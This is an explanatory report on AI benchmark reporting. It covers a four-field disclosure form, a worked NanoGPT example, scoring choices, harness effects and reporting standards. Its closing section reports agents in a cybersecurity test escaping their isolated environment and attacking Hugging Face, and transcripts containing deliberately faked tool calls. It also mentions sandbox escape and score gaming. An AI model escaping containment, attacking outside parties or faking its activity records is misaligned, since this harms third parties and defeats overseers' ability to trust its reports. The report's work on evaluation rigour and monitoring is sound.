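For the harness and budget, the coders disagreed in 11 documents about whether the description identified the harness, and the adjudicator marked all 11 as partial. If all 11 had counted as full, the rate of full reporting would have been 42% instead of 13%, but that is an extreme case because a full report also needs two of the other details. The safest reading is that most documents give some information about how evaluators ran the model, and most omit details a reader would need.

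Some of the disagreement may come from the coders' choice of benchmark rather than from the items. They chose the same benchmark in only 25 of the 35 documents that both included, so they may have been describing different tests in the other ten.

### The four-field form

Angulo and colleagues propose attaching a short form to every published score. It has four fields:

- **Strata:** scores for subgroups, such as common and rare diseases, with the number of questions in each.
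- **Elicitation budget:** the harness and its version, the limits on the model, the number of attempts and how the evaluator combined them.
- **Contamination controls:** for each of the five types, "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable".
- **Regeneration:** whether the test's makers have published a way to produce new questions.

Evaluators may enter "unknown" because an outside evaluator can't inspect a closed model's training data. Requiring a definite answer would reward guessing and penalise evaluators who admit they don't know. Readers can also see from an "unknown" that the evaluator considered the question, which they can't see from a blank.

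For each "unknown", the evaluator should say whether nobody outside the company could check, nobody did check, or the answer is confidential, so that the entry doesn't become an easy way to avoid the question. Evaluators can test for distributional contamination themselves by altering the tasks, and for acquired contamination by reading their own logs, so "unknown" for either one usually means they didn't check.

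If an agent could conceivably break out of its test environment, the evaluator may list acquired contamination as "controlled" only after monitoring the environment's boundary from outside. The paper's own sample form lists it as controlled but records no such monitoring, and Angulo and colleagues acknowledge that their rule would change the entry to "unknown".

### The form filled in for Claude Fable 5

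In Prime Intellect's best NanoGPT result, Claude Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap. The result is a useful test of the form because the company disclosed much more than most evaluators do. Here, direct contamination means training on the contest's code and submissions, and derivative contamination means learning the methods from papers.

| Field | Entry | Not stated |
|---|---|---|
| Strata | One task, so no subgroups | Whether the recipe works for other models |
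| Elicitation budget | Claude Code at high effort, eight H200s, 8.7 days; best early run continued | Version of Claude Code, number of Fable 5 runs, cost in dollars |
| Direct | Unknown: the contest is public | Whether Fable 5 trained on it |
| Derivative | Not controlled: remembered papers allowed | Which methods the model already knew |
| Temporal | Unknown: training cut-offs differ between models | Fable 5's cut-off |
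| Distributional | Not controlled: no altered version of the task | How much the score would change |
| Acquired | Unknown: no internet, and a proxy logged all outside traffic | Whether anyone checked the proxy's logs for an escape |
| Regeneration | Public task, harness and logs, but no way to generate new tasks | – |

The "unknown" entry for acquired contamination seems harsh because it doesn't show that Prime Intellect's precautions were stronger than most. Prime Intellect isolated the agent and had a separate model audit the runs every hour until hundreds of reports had turned up no cheating.

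Other evidence can partly fill in the temporal entry. Fable 5's training data predates January 2026, according to Epoch AI, and the best public result on this track was still 3,225 steps in spring 2026. Memorized submissions to this track could therefore explain at most 65 steps of the model's 564-step improvement. Older papers and submissions to the main track could have contributed more.

The form also has no place for the baseline and the reference, two numbers that matter on an open-ended task. Fable 5's 82% means little without the 3,290 and 2,600 steps it is based on. The form also doesn't cover score gaming, which Angulo and colleagues think needs a separate record. An evaluator could add all of this in a few lines.

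### Best result or average result

Two evaluators with the same logs can publish very different scores if they choose different measures. The security company Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol on CyScenarioBench, a set of long hacking challenges, and OpenAI's system card reports the results in two ways. The model solved 7 of the 11 challenges (64%), but its average success rate was only 28%. If every challenge counts equally in that average, the model's average success rate on the seven challenges it solved was about 44% (0.28 × 11 / 7).

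Both numbers are correct. The 64% is more useful for assessing the risk from an attacker who can keep trying, and the 28% for assessing how likely a job is to get done on the first attempt.

Reporting only the best result can also hide progress. The UK's AI Security Institute gave two models ten attempts each at a simulated attack on a company network. GPT-5.6 Sol completed it seven times and GPT-5.5 twice, but a table of challenges solved at least once would show a tie. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then:

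chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With ten attempts, a model that succeeds 20% of the time has an 89% chance of at least one success, and a model that succeeds 70% of the time is almost certain to have one.

Averages can also hide unreliability. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o had the fifth-highest average of eight models on a data-collection test but scored zero in its worst run. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 never scored below 0.787 out of 1.

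On an optimisation task, users often want the best of several runs, because anyone can run several agents and keep the fastest program. But the evaluator still has to report how many runs it took.

### Harness, reasoning effort and stopping time

The same paper gives an extreme example of a harness doing the model's work. In the original version of the data-collection test, the harness retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Kimi and Claude models both scored 97.5, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The scorer also checked the format of the data rather than its accuracy. When the researchers left those steps to the models and scored the data against the correct records, the eight models' scores ranged from 0 to 0.974 out of 1.

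τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, has a sounder scorer, but switching between its own four harnesses still changed one model's score by up to 26.7 percentage points and altered the ranking of models.

The harness had a smaller effect in Prime Intellect's experiment. Kimi K3 reached 2,930 steps with Prime Intellect's harness and 2,974 with Kimi's. The 44-step difference is about 6 percentage points of the gap, less than the usual difference between two runs with the same harness after a day.

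Reasoning effort may also matter less than expected. Prime Intellect ran Fable 5 at high effort and Claude Opus 5 at maximum, which looks unfair to Fable 5, but a few test runs at different settings often gave similar results. OpenAI found that higher effort sometimes made its models worse at training another model, because they focused too narrowly on the score.

Stopping time had a clearer effect, as in this comparison from the same experiment:

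| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Final gap closed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 27.5% | 33.6% | 3.4 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15.9% | 39.4% | 3.0 days |

Sol Pro was well ahead after a day, but Opus 4.8 finished ahead in slightly less total time. An evaluator with a one-day limit would have ranked Sol Pro first. Each model had only one long run, so luck may explain part of the reversal.

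### Three tests called NanoGPT

Readers could easily mistake the NanoGPT results published by OpenAI, Prime Intellect and METR for measurements of the same thing.

| | OpenAI | Prime Intellect | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity to reduce | Training time | Training steps | Training time |
| Starting point | Unnamed baseline | 3,290 steps | Record 78, 85.6 seconds |
| Hardware | One H100 | Eight H200s | 32 H100s |
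| Limit | Under a day, according to Prime Intellect | None fixed; up to 8.7 days | $10,000 and five days |
| Runs per model | Not stated | Usually at least three, best one continued | One |
| Main result | Share of baseline time removed | Share of gap to human result closed | Expenditure horizon |

The formulas alone rule out a direct comparison. OpenAI uses:

score = (baseline time − agent's time) / baseline time

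A perfect score would require training a model in zero seconds. If Prime Intellect had used this formula with steps instead of seconds, Fable 5 would have scored 17% (564 / 3,290) instead of 82%, and the human result would have been 21%.

OpenAI scores the best human solution at 72.38%, or about 3.6 times as fast as the baseline. But OpenAI's card links to a contest record from November 2024, which was about five minutes. By March 2026, contestants had cut the time to 85.6 seconds. If that speedup held on OpenAI's hardware, the newer record would score about 92%, so a model that matched OpenAI's human reference would be far behind the best people.

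The old reference also makes contamination more likely. METR found that agents starting from the same record recalled later speedups, and OpenAI's description of its NanoGPT test does not mention a check for this.

The sizes of these results can't be compared across the three tests, but the order of the models is some evidence of which models are better. METR and Prime Intellect both found that Opus 4.8 did better than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI and Prime Intellect both found that GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.5 too. Agreement between such different set-ups makes it less likely that one harness or budget produced the ranking. Comparisons within a single set-up are easier to defend, provided the models had equal time and enough runs.

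### STREAM and Evaluation Cards

Two other reporting schemes overlap with the four-field form. STREAM, a 2025 standard first written for tests of chemical and biological risks, calls for more detail about the harness and budget, and for confidence intervals and the number of runs. According to Angulo and colleagues, it has no requirement on contamination or subgroup scores. They designed their form to be used alongside it.

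*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) instead collects existing results automatically, so that evaluators have less to fill in. Its system covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. It records which part of a benchmark and which scoring rule each number refers to, and flags missing information. Of the results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum output length. All the results from agent tests lacked the limits on the run.

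These figures probably overstate how little evaluators disclose. Much of the data comes from leaderboards, which may copy a paper's score without the settings the paper describes. The system also found that for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers can rarely check one source against another. In about half of the 181 cases where different organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5%.

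Evaluation Cards are the most practical of the three for searching and comparing many scores. But they treat contamination as something to settle before a test begins, while an agent may find the answers during the run. The simplest solution would be to add the five contamination entries to an Evaluation Card and use STREAM's more detailed questions for the budget. If evaluators had to fill in three separate forms for each score, most would probably fill in none.

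### Can anyone check the answers?

The strongest objection is that evaluators fill in the forms themselves. A company that wants to look good can write "controlled" five times, and Angulo and colleagues accept that their form can't prevent a false claim. They also warn that a form filled in as a ritual would be worse than no form. Their audit measured what documents disclosed and did not test whether the disclosures were true.

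Publishing logs partly addresses the objection. Shao and colleagues argue that an evaluator should keep the task's rules, the agent's actions, the submitted work and the scorer's output, so that another person can trace how the agent earned its score. Prime Intellect published most of this for its runs, so an outsider can check whether Fable 5 looked up an answer or how many recipes it tried, instead of relying on the company's account.

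However, logs from inside the test environment are not always reliable. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research estimated that more than 7% of the transcripts they studied contained deliberately faked tool calls. This is why Angulo and colleagues want a separate record from outside the environment.

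Logs also cannot show what a model was trained on. For a closed model, only the developer can check the entries on direct contamination, and usually those on derivative and temporal contamination. An outside auditor could confirm them if the developer agreed to give access to the training data. Until then, "unknown" will often be the honest entry for those three types, and an unexplained "controlled" warrants more suspicion than "unknown".
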